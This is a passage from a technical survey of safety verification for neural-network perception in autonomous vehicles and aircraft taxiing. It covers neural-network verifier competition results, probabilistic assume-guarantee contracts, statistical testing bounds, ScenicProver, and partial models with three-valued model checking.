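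*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to connect such a proof to the rest of the system. The designer derives the network's specification from the system's safety property and writes it in a language called Vehicle. Software translates the specification into a training objective, queries for a network verifier, and code for a theorem prover, where the designer completes the proof about the whole system. The verifier and the theorem prover therefore work from the same statement about the network.

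### What current verifiers can prove

Most leading verifiers calculate bounds on the value of every neuron, layer by layer, for the whole set of inputs at once. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the guarantee holds, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 queries. Each query specifies a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit, and the tool must either prove that the condition holds for the whole set or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

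The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because it depends on which problems researchers proposed and the teams voted into the track. Results vary widely with the kind of network:

- **Few inputs.** Three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and some never finished. Three tools also settled all 12 queries about safety certificates for simple control tasks. Those queries cover every state within given limits, but the systems have only two to six state variables.
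- **Small images.** For two classifiers of 32 by 32 pixel images, each with a few million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries. Each query concerns slight changes to a single picture.
- **Networks trained to make proofs easier.** The best tool settled 38 of 60 queries from a deliberately difficult set. One of the networks in this set classifies 57% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable for only 35%, when each pixel may change by 8 levels out of 255.

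TaxiNet's images measure 360 by 200 pixels. The competition's object-detection problem uses a cut-down network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Some competition problems avoid the large number of pixels by putting a second network in front of the first. This *generative* network generates an image from a few numbers. In one problem, these numbers are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings, and the first network estimates the distance from the image. Because the true distance is now an input to the combined network, a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to it. This condition has the same form as the braking network's contract. The two best tools each proved it for 8 of 21 queries and found counterexamples for 12. Another problem uses the same approach for a taxiing aircraft. Such proofs cover only the images that the generative network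 can produce, and someone still has to show that these represent what a real camera records.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026 but say that borderline cases remain.

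VNN-COMP mostly tests networks separately from the vehicles they control. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a category in another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, for networks that control a physical process described by differential equations.

### When the condition is too strict

Even the weakest condition may be too strong for any existing network. TaxiNet's errors are unevenly spread, though their averages of 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees seem small next to zones more than 5 m and 23 degrees wide. In one set of measurements that Păsăreanu and her colleagues report, the network places the aircraft correctly 96% of the time when it is in the centre zone but only 60% when it is in the right zone. When the aircraft is pointing right, the network's estimate of its heading is correct only 52% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, as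 the researchers assume in their model, an aircraft in the right zone and pointing right receives an unsafe estimate about 26% of the time.

They also calculated how likely a real network would be to break the assumption during a run, for a more accurate and a less accurate version of TaxiNet. For both versions, the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. If the system aborts at each violation, it stays safe but frequently stops working, as Pasareanu acknowledges.

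Because the condition also depends on the controller, a designer can loosen it without improving the network. If the vehicle in the braking example started braking at an estimate of 20 m rather than 17 m, it could tolerate overestimates of 5 m rather than 2 m. However, it would also brake earlier, sometimes for obstacles that are still far away.

### What a monitor can check

Engineers can check the condition with a monitor while the system runs instead of proving it in advance. But the braking condition refers to the true distance, and the vehicle has a network because that distance is unknown. The image alone is not enough to determine whether the estimate is within 2 m of the true distance.

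Păsăreanu and her colleagues therefore generate a second assumption about the estimates alone. This one can be stricter, because it must be safe for every true state the vehicle might be in. They note that sometimes no sequence of estimates satisfies it.

In the braking example, a condition that can be checked from the estimates alone would have to be much stricter. The camera may first capture an obstacle from just over 19 m, and at 10 m/s the vehicle can be 15 m away 0.4 s later. A monitor that receives only the estimates cannot rule this out, because the estimates may be wrong. It would have to require an estimate of 17 m or less by the first frame captured at least 0.4 s after the obstacle comes into view. The vehicle would then brake for every obstacle almost as soon as it appeared, even one 80 m away.

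TaxiNet avoids this problem only because of how the researchers model the aircraft. In the model, the aircraft starts centred and pointing straight, and each command has exactly one result. The monitor can therefore work out the aircraft's position from the commands alone, and reject any estimate that would make the controller issue a dangerous command there. A network that ignored the camera and always output "centred, pointing straight" would satisfy the assumption forever, because a modelled aircraft that starts straight and keeps going straight never drifts.

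The approach of Păsăreanu and her colleagues implicitly considers all conditions that affect what the camera sees, but not those that make the aircraft drift, such as a crosswind. Their statement that it implicitly considers all possible environment conditions is therefore too broad. If they added drift to the model, the aircraft's possible positions would spread out with every step, and eventually no estimate would be safe in all of them.

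So a useful monitor needs other evidence about the true state. A second sensor, such as radar, could supply it, but the safety argument would then rely on that sensor. Alternatively, the network could report how uncertain it is. Zheng and colleagues recommend that its interface include an uncertainty estimate and allow the answer "unknown".

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) develops this idea, using aircraft taxiing as an example. It starts with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, designed as if perception were perfect. It then uses images with known true states to convert the perception network into one that outputs a set of possible states rather than a single estimate. Together, the shield and the converted network provide a local safety guarantee.

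*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives a safety guarantee for a run of H steps. Let β be a lower bound on the probability that the shield selects an action that would be allowed under perfect perception, and γ a lower bound on the probability that such an action keeps the system in its safe region. The run is then safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, provided that the data have captured the network's true error rates, which they do with a stated confidence. The bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. If βγ is 0.999, the bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps per second.

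## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The network's contract in the braking example requires every estimate to be within 2 m when visibility is good. One frame with an error of 3 m breaks it, and the derivation then supports no conclusion about the vehicle. Nobody can rule out such a frame, because no proof covers every image the camera might record. Engineers can argue that some conventional software may contain no faults, but that argument is hard to believe for a trained network. Bensalem and colleagues add that failures of such networks are easy to find. They conclude that an absolute guarantee is infeasible in practice and propose a statistical one.

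A *probabilistic contract* adds a number p to the assumption A and the guarantee G. A component satisfies it when a randomly drawn trace meets the condition "if A holds, then G holds" with probability at least p:

P(A ⇒ G) ≥ p.

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, gave an early version of these contracts and showed that they can still be combined part by part. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, use the definition above in a software tool.

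A randomly drawn trace has to come from some distribution. Engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use its *operational profile*. A network's error rate is the total probability, under that profile, of the inputs it gets wrong. So p depends on where and how the network is used, and can differ from one city to another.

The definition also counts every trace outside the assumption as a success. If visibility is good on only one drive in ten, a network that fails on every good-visibility drive still satisfies its contract with p = 0.9. A designer who wants to know how the network performs in good visibility needs the probability of G given A.

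### One bad frame in a thousand

Suppose the network's error exceeds 2 m in one frame in 1,000, and the camera captures 100 frames as the vehicle drives towards an obstacle. The chance that at least one of these frames is bad depends on how the failures are related.

- The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances, here 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. It holds however the failures are related.
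- If frames fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095.
- If failures are perfectly correlated, all 100 frames are bad or none is, and the chance is 0.001.

The error rate per frame is the same in each case, but the results differ by a factor of 100. Real failures usually fall in between. If they come in bursts of ten frames, a burst begins about once in 10,000 frames, and the chance of a bad frame among the 100 is about 0.01.

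Correlation lowers the risk here because one bad frame is enough to break the contract. Many systems tolerate single errors, and correlation raises the risk for them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses track of the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. With one miss in 1,000 frames, the two kinds of system compare as follows.

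| How frames fail | At least one failure in 100 frames | Failure in all of 14 given frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.095 | 10⁻⁴² |
| All together | 0.001 | 0.001 |

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found the same effect in simulations of cars following another vehicle. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

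Engineers therefore need to know what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts two causes of wrong position readings. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from one reading to the next, but an oncoming car whose surface reflects the signal badly affects every reading of that car.

A designer can sometimes get a tighter bound, without assuming anything about dependence, by requiring a weaker condition. The weakest condition for the braking example requires one estimate of 17 m or less, no later than the first frame captured at 15 m or less. If that frame is accurate within 2 m, the condition is met, so the chance of violating it is at most the chance that this frame is off by more than 2 m. If the rate of one in 1,000 applies to frames captured at about 15 m, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The rate has to be measured at that distance, because it could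 be higher there than the average over all distances.

### Combining the parts

The union bound also combines contracts for different parts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold on the same trace with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Suppose the network meets its weakest condition with probability 0.999, the brakes meet their contract with probability 0.999, and someone has proved the controller's contract. Then, with probability at least 0.998, either the vehicle stops in time or one of the outside assumptions fails. This is true even if a cold morning affects both the camera and the brakes.

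To get a better figure than the union bound, engineers must find out how often the parts fail together. When engineers expect failures to coincide, Bensalem and colleagues recommend stating the perception error for the current input, because an average over all inputs hides the coincidence. The most important case is the joint failure of a network and the guard meant to catch its mistakes, which a later section covers.

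### Estimating p from tests

Testing can show only that p is probably above some value. Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles works for any independent trials. Solving it for the failure rate q at 95% confidence gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bound the rate at one in 1,000. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives the bound for any number of failures.

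The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If developers used it on many networks, the bound would be correct for at least 95% of them. The 95% is not the probability that this network is safe.

The rule places strict demands on the test data:

- **The trials must be independent.** At ten frames per second, 3,000 frames is five minutes of driving, perhaps on one street in one kind of light. Such a recording is closer to one trial than to 3,000. It is safer to count each drive towards an obstacle as one trial, with different obstacles, places and days. Then 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate per obstacle directly, and nobody has to guess how frames are related.
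- **The trials must come from the operational profile.** Clean results on sunny roads give no bound for wet ones.
- **The data must be new to the network.** A network can do well on images from its training set and badly on others.
- **The number of trials must be fixed in advance.** A tester who stops as soon as the result looks good will report bounds that are too favourable.

The true distances also have to be known accurately enough to decide whether each estimate was within 2 m.

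### ScenicProver

Some parts of a system are easy to prove correct, some can only be tested, and some come with a supplier's data sheet. ScenicProver combines all three kinds of evidence. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random situations, such as driving scenes, that a simulator can turn into test runs.

The user first divides the system into components. Each component has declared inputs and outputs, readings from the environment, actions on the environment and possibly an internal state. Its body can be readable code or a black box. The user then writes contracts in a form of temporal logic. One contract in the braking case study requires the next throttle command to be full braking whenever the next distance reading is at or below a safety buffer plus the sensor error.

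Each contract needs evidence, which gives a lower bound p and a confidence c:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates the system in random scenes, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If Lean accepts it, p is 1. This works only for components written in a restricted part of the language, without loops.
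- **Assumptions.** The user states p and c directly, for example on the basis of a manufacturer's specification.

ScenicProver uses Pacti to compute the combined contracts and accepts a Lean proof where Pacti cannot show that one contract refines another. Refinement leaves the probability p unchanged. Composing two contracts gives a probability of p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂ if the evidence for each is independent. Independence matters little at high confidence, since two bounds with 99.9% confidence give 99.8% with or without it, rounded to one decimal place. The tool prints an assurance case that traces the final figure back to each test, proof and assumption.

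Vin and colleagues also introduce *weak merge*, which combines two contracts on the same part that apply in different conditions. If the first contract's conditions occur with probability w, the merged contract holds with probability at least wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. When someone has already proved the first contract, the tester can spend all the simulation time on the other conditions.

#### The braking case study

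In the main case study, a car must always stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is assumed to be accurate to within 0.1 m if the other car is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser is assumed to be equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. No accuracy is assumed for the camera. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading is. This argument covers about 35% of the simulated situations.

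Vin and colleagues compared two analyses, each with eight hours of simulation. The baseline tested perception in all conditions. The compositional analysis used the sensor guarantees where they applied and tested perception only in the other 65% of situations. Both analyses took the controller's contract from a proof and assumed that the brakes work as specified with 99% probability.

| | Baseline | With sensor guarantees |
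|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519, of which 3,643 were simulated |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Share of runs without failure | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the car (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row comes from the union bound, for example 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of the compositional analysis gave a better bound than eight hours of the baseline.

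The published counts suggest that most of this gain did not come from saving simulation time. Both analyses estimate the probability that perception is accurate across all conditions, so their shares of successful runs should differ only by chance. They differ by 2.55 percentage points, which is most of the 3-point gain and far more than chance would explain at these sample sizes. The most likely explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes miss the 0.1 m bound in conditions where the contracts assume they never do. The baseline would count those failures, while the compositional analysis would leave them out. If so, the higher figure is correct only for sensors more accurate than the simulated ones.

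The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, gave a clearer result. The baseline had no failures in 1,752 runs, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. Assumed and proved contracts covered 53% of the situations, so the same eight hours counted as 3,718 runs, again without a failure. This raised the bound to 99.81%, which halves the upper bound on the failure rate. The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand, while Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI tool.

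Both case studies use simulated sensors that add random errors to the true value, not a real perception network. The bounds apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

### TaxiNet as a chain of random errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a real network, TaxiNet, and real measurements of its errors. The analysis starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often a network produces each output for each true state, built from 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right.

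They then replaced the camera and network with a random draw from these frequencies. At each step, the model draws an estimate according to the aircraft's true state, the controller chooses a command from the estimate, and the aircraft moves to its next state. This model is a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second.

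The first two steps can be calculated by hand. The aircraft starts centred and pointing straight. With the published frequencies, the controller needlessly turns right with probability 0.27, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies the aircraft as pointing left. This leaves the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller then turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the permitted angle. The chance of exceeding that angle within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

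Multiplying the two figures is justified only because the model draws each estimate independently. If a skid mark caused the first error, it may still be in view at the second step, and the probability of a second error in the same direction could be much higher than 0.037.

The same issue affects a run-time check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. The check rejects an image when TaxiNet's internal values suggest a mistake. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and TaxiNet was more accurate on those, so the calculated risk fell. The calculated chance of aborting was very small. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row from a given starting point is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But they may not be independent, because low sun could cause all ten.

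Frequencies from a finite set of images are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they could not go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that a confusion matrix uses one error rate for a whole zone, although the true rate changes as the vehicle moves through it. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. They use the union bound to make the intervals wide enough to hold jointly, then widen them again to allow for changes in the rate within a bin. PRISM then calculates a range for the probability of safety.

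They tried this on a simulated car that approached a stationary obstacle from 50 m at 20 m/s, using a real object detector. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Their range contained the measured safety rate with its margin of error for every bin width they tried, while a model built from single estimates never contained the true rate. The intervals require independent data points, but all 181,000 came from only 500 drives, so neighbouring images were probably not independent.

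### When test conditions differ from operation

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes representative images and a distribution that does not change over time. The most serious objection to the method is that these assumptions may fail, because an airport may have more night traffic, rain or worn paint than the test set. In her slides, Păsăreanu replies that the system should be safe at least in the average case that the data represent. This makes the analysis useful for rejecting a bad design, but it does not justify quoting the result as the risk in operation.

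Lighting can greatly change how often a perception network is wrong. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network was right for 964 bright images and wrongly reported a turn to one side for 44. In the dark, it was right for 499 images and made the same mistake for 621. A single matrix for both conditions would depend mainly on the proportion of dark images in the dataset.

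A designer can remove the dependence on the mix of conditions by estimating p separately for each condition and using the lowest value. If a contract holds with probability 0.999 in daylight and 0.95 at night, it holds with probability at least 0.95 for any mix of the two. This requires more testing, because each condition needs its own 3/n bound, and it does not cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

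## Partial models for checking a design with parts left open

A tester needs a trained network to estimate an error rate, but designers usually have to choose the controller, brakes and sensors before they have one. They can still check the design by building a *partial model*, in which they explicitly mark the parts or behaviours left open. In *Partial models*, Famelis, Ben-David and colleagues treat such a model as the set of its possible *completions*, each of which fills every gap in one particular way.

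A design can have gaps for several reasons. The designer may not have decided yet, for example, whether to fit a radar. The team may not know how an existing part behaves, as when a supplier delivers a brake unit with no data sheet. Arora and Rao (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, also count modules as gaps if nobody has established their correctness. The designer may also leave out a learned part on purpose because no description of it would be both accurate and small enough to check.

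The reason a part is open determines what counts as a good result. If the designer has not decided what the part will do, one safe completion is enough, because the designer can choose it. If the part is unknown or learned, every completion has to be safe, because nobody on the team chooses what the part does in a given frame. A learned part also tends to stay open, because the designer has no usable description of the network to put into the model, even after training.

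### May and must transitions

*Modal transition systems* are a common notation for open behaviour. They are labelled transition systems, like those in the TaxiNet analysis, but with two kinds of transition. Every completion has all the *must* transitions, but it can include or omit each *may* transition. Formally, every must transition also counts as a may transition, since whatever is required is also allowed.

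Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, use a simple email system as an example. With names added for the states, its diagram looks like this:

- from Waiting, a must transition "receive" leads to Received;
- from Received, a must transition "deliver" leads back to Waiting;
- from Received, a may transition "check" leads to Checked;
- from Checked, a must transition "deliver" leads back to Waiting.

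A system that only receives and delivers emails is a completion, and so is one that scans some emails for viruses and decrypts others. A system that deletes emails is not a completion, because the model has no arrow for deletion.

One modal transition system refines another if it keeps all of the other's must transitions and adds no behaviour beyond the other's may transitions. A designer can therefore refine a model by making a may transition compulsory or deleting it. The model is complete when no optional behaviour is left.

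### True, false and unknown

A check on a partial model has three possible verdicts. Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, give exact rules for them. For the claim that some condition always holds, the verdict is

- true if the condition is true in every state on every path of may transitions;
- false if some path of must transitions reaches a state where the condition is false;
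- unknown otherwise.

Properties of the email system can be true, false or unknown. "The system never checks an email before receiving it" is true, because the only arrow into Checked starts at Received. "The system checks every email before delivering it" is false, because every completion includes the must transitions "receive" and "deliver" and can therefore deliver an unchecked email. "The system never checks an email" is unknown, because a may transition leads to Checked but no path of must transitions does.

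The roles are reversed for claims that something is possible. To show that the system can deliver an email, a tool has to find a path of must transitions that leads to delivery, and to refute the claim it has to show that no path of may transitions does.

Facts about a state can be open too. Arora and Rao show that an ordinary model checker can then produce the verdict in at most two runs. In the first run, the tool fills every gap in the way worst for the property, and if the property still holds, the verdict is true. In the second, it fills every gap in the best way, and if the property still fails, the verdict is false. If neither run settles the verdict, it is unknown. If the property mentions the negation of a fact, the tool treats that negation as a separate fact, so that each can take its worst value.

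*From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues, 2017) works through such a case for a medical device that measures depth perception in young patients. In two of the states, the designer had left open which level the device assigns to the patient. The property required that a patient who makes a mistake not remain at the second level without a certified result. The checker found a run that ended in one of the two states and violated the property when the open facts were set to false, but it found no violation when they were set to true. The verdict was therefore unknown, and the designer could see which decision it depended on.

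Arora and Rao apply the same idea to probabilities. Suppose a property must hold in at least 90% of runs. The verdict is true if at least 90% of runs satisfy the property whatever the unknown module does, and false if more than 10% violate it whatever the module does. The verdict can therefore be definite even when some runs remain undecided.

### What a definite verdict guarantees

Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues state as a theorem that a definite verdict on a partial model, whether true or false, also holds for every complete model it stands for. For a claim that something always holds, a true verdict carries over because a completion can only follow may transitions, so if all paths made of may transitions are safe, all of the completion's paths are too. A false verdict carries over because every completion contains all the must transitions, and therefore any violating path made only of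 them.

A designer who gets a definite verdict early therefore doesn't have to repeat the check if later work only fills gaps. An unknown verdict can become true or false, or stay unknown, as the designer fills the gaps.

In *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018) point out that a check can return "unknown" even when every completion of the design would give the same answer. The simplest case is the claim "the robot is moving or it is not moving" in a state where movement is left open. Every completion satisfies the claim, but under the three-valued rules both halves are unknown, so the whole claim is unknown too. A stricter definition of the verdict, which compares all the completions, avoids this. Menghi and colleagues cite earlier work that found no difference between the two definitions for most formulas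 of practical use.

### The braking example with the network left open

In the braking example, the controller, brakes and vehicle are unchanged, and the assumptions about the street still hold. The vehicle drives at 10 m/s until it brakes. The network is now a gap, so after each frame every possible estimate is a may transition. The property to check is that the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle.

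| Network's estimates | Independent radar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | None | Unknown |
| Within 2 m of the true distance | None | True |
| Any number | Triggers braking at a reading of 16 m or less; error at most 1 m; nothing can override it | True |

If the network's outputs are left arbitrary, one possible completion always reports 80 m, so the vehicle never brakes and hits the obstacle. Another always reports the true distance, and the vehicle stops in time. Because the result depends on the completion, the verdict has to be unknown. Păsăreanu and her colleagues also start from arbitrary outputs when they compute the missing bound.

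The designer now imposes a 2 m error bound by deleting every may transition whose estimate is more than 2 m from the true distance. This refines the first model. The earlier derivation applies to every remaining path, so the verdict is true, and it holds for any network that meets the bound, including one that nobody has trained yet.

**A radar that nothing can override.** Suppose the radar first detects the obstacle from more than 15 m away, and the interval between its readings plus the delay until the brakes take hold is at most 0.5 s, as with the camera. The last reading before the one that triggers braking was above 16 m. Since the error is at most 1 m, the true distance was above 15 m, and the vehicle stops in time from there, as in the earlier derivation. It also stops in time if the first reading triggers braking. This argument doesn't depend on the network, which could only make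 the vehicle brake earlier.

The radar's threshold cannot be lower. If it were 15.5 m, for instance, a reading just above it could come from an obstacle 14.5 m away, and the vehicle might need half a metre more than that to stop. With a good network, the radar would seldom have to act, because an exact estimate from the network triggers braking at 17 m.

The argument holds only if nothing can override the radar. If the controller could release the brakes whenever the network reports a clear road, some path of may transitions would again end in a collision and the verdict would return to unknown. The argument also needs evidence about the radar rather than the network, and a later section covers how engineers assure such a guard.

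The verdict on "the vehicle never brakes on an empty road" is unknown in every row of the table, so none of the three models shows that the vehicle avoids needless braking. The 2 m bound applies only to frames that show the obstacle, so even a network that meets it may report 5 m on an empty road.

Refinement also doesn't measure how far a component falls short of the one in the model. If the radar's error can reach 1.1 m, the vehicle might be 0.1 m short of the distance it needs and hit the obstacle at up to 1 m/s. If the error can reach 5 m, it might be 4 m short and hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. The second radar is far more dangerous, but neither refines the radar in the model, so the verdict doesn't apply to either.

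Bauer and colleagues address this problem by measuring how far a system is from its specification. In a timed version of their email example, the distance is zero for a system that meets every time limit and small for one that receives emails slightly too slowly. It is infinite for a system that can check an email forever without delivering it.

### Gaps in diagrams

Modal transition systems describe behaviour, but much of an early design consists of diagrams of parts and connections. Michalis Famelis, Rick Salay and Marsha Chechik at the University of Toronto developed partial models for such diagrams. Salay, Famelis and Chechik, in *Language Independent Refinement using Partial Modeling*, identify four kinds of gap that can occur in any modelling language. In a diagram of the braking system, they could look like this:

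- the radar may turn out not to exist;
- the box labelled "camera" may stand for several cameras;
- the boxes "distance estimator" and "obstacle tracker" may turn out to be the same part;
- the diagram may lack parts that the finished system will have.

The technique is called MAVO, and Salay and Chechik (2015), in *A Generalized Formal Framework for Partial Modeling*, later generalised it.

Salay, Chechik and Gorzny, in *Towards a Methodology for Verifying Partial Model Refinements*, translate these models into first-order logic to define when one partial model refines another. A designer who fills a gap can then check that the new diagram only narrows the set of alternatives and does not change anything already decided.

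Without a partial model, a designer would have to pick one alternative early or examine each one separately, and ten independent yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 alternatives. *Partial Models*, by Famelis, Salay and Chechik, reports an experiment comparing reasoning with partial models to traditional ways of handling uncertainty, and a case study applying such reasoning to open-source software.

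### Topological proofs

Designers also change decisions they have already made. The preservation theorem does not cover such a *revision*, which can add, delete or alter states and transitions. *TOrPEDO* (Menghi, Rizzi and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that helps check revisions. When a property is true, the tool also computes a *topological proof*, a list of the parts of the model that are enough to make it true. The property stays true as long as a revision leaves those parts unchanged. When the verdict is unknown, a similar list shows what must stay the same to keep the property from becoming false.

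Their example is a vacuum-cleaner robot with four states: Off, Idle, Moving and Cleaning. For each state, the designer records whether the robot is on, is moving, is sucking up dust and has reached the cleaning site, and leaves some of these facts open. One requirement is that the robot must be on before it can move. The verdict is true, and the proof consists of the following facts:

- Off is the only starting state;
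- the robot is not moving in Off or Idle;
- the robot is on in Moving and Cleaning;
- all the transitions are as drawn.

Suppose the designer then decides that the robot moves while cleaning and that it has not reached the site when idle. Neither decision affects the list, so the requirement still holds and nobody has to run the model checker.

A second requirement is that a robot that is on and not moving must be sucking up dust. It fails because in Idle the robot is on but neither moves nor sucks up dust. In the 2018 version of the example, the designer repairs this by making the robot move in Idle, which is odd for an idle robot but satisfies the formula. The repair changes an item on the first requirement's list, so the list no longer proves that requirement and the tool has to repeat the analysis. The first requirement still holds, because the robot is already on in Idle, so a change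 to a listed item shows only that a requirement might fail.

To find the list, the tool writes the model and the negation of the property as a set of logical formulas. If the property holds, these formulas contradict each other. A solver finds a subset that is contradictory on its own, and the tool translates that subset back into parts of the model. Any revision that keeps those parts also keeps the contradiction, so it cannot violate the property.

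#### The evaluation

Menghi and colleagues tested the tool on three published models of a telephone call, each in four successive versions, and checked five properties on each version, for a total of 60 combinations. The property was false in 14 of them, and the tool produced a proof for the other 46. On average the proofs were about 60% smaller than the models. The smallest had 2 elements for a model of size 88. The largest relative to its model had 23 elements out of 31, which leaves a designer who has to preserve them little room to change anything.

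They then compared each new version with the proofs from the version before it. In 31 of 39 cases (79%) the proof still held, so the tool did not have to repeat the analysis. In the other eight, the revision had changed something on the list. In the published results, the property had become false in all eight, so none of these warnings was a false alarm.

These results are encouraging, but the models were very small, with five to seven states each. The researchers had also altered some of the published models to suit the experiment, and they acknowledge that this could have made the models unrealistic. The time needed to compute a proof soon becomes a problem for larger models. The 2021 version of the tool handled randomly generated models with fewer than 40 states within two hours, while its predecessor could not handle any model with more than 20 states in that time.

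The 79% figure also makes the saving in time look clearer than it is. Menghi and colleagues report that running the model checker takes negligible time compared with computing the proof, so a designer who only wants the new verdict could run the checker again after each revision. The proof is more useful as an explanation, because it shows which decisions a property depends on before anyone changes them.

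The tool also treats the system as one model. In the later version of the 2018 paper, Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2020) suggest extending the method to systems of several components by extracting the part of the proof that concerns each one. This could be valuable for the braking system. A proof for the model with the radar would need no item about the network's estimates, so the network's developers could change them freely, but a proof for the model without the radar would have to include the 2 m bound.

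### Gaps that the designer has not marked

A checker treats as open only what the designer has marked as open. If the braking model describes the controller as complete, the check covers only the behaviour the model describes. The real controller might restart after a dip in voltage and ignore the sensors for a second, but the checker would still return "true" because no path in the model contains a restart.

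Tools can find some unmarked gaps by looking for places where a model stops. *Execution of Partial State Machine Models* (Bagherzadeh, Kahani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic light in which the user console's behaviour is missing entirely and the controller has a state, "yellow", with no way out. The paper's tool detects such places automatically and inserts decision points, where a tester can supply the missing behaviour while the model runs. This method does not reveal faults that leave the model looking complete, such as a wrong transition or a missing restart in the controller.

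Marking too much as open causes the opposite problem, because every verdict becomes unknown. The same happens when a model merges too many situations into one state. In the method of Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues, a transition between two merged states is a must transition only if every original state in the first has a transition into the second. One such original transition is enough to make it a may transition. Coarse merging therefore tends to leave few must transitions and many may transitions.

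Suppose the braking model recorded only whether the obstacle is more than 17 m away. A vehicle in the nearer state could be 17 m or 1 m from the obstacle, so some path of may transitions would end in a collision even with the 2 m bound, and the verdict would be unknown. The usual remedy is to split the state that causes the unknown verdict and check again. This increases the number of states, and Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues note that repeated splitting does not always lead to a definite verdict.

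A more dangerous mistake is to leave out an interaction. In the braking model, the network can affect the rest of the vehicle only through its distance estimate. But suppose the network and the radar's software share a computer, and the network takes longer to process a crowded scene. The radar's readings then have to wait, the delay exceeds 0.5 s, and the vehicle may hit the obstacle. The model's verdict is still "true whatever the network does", because the model doesn't connect the network's workload to the radar's timing.

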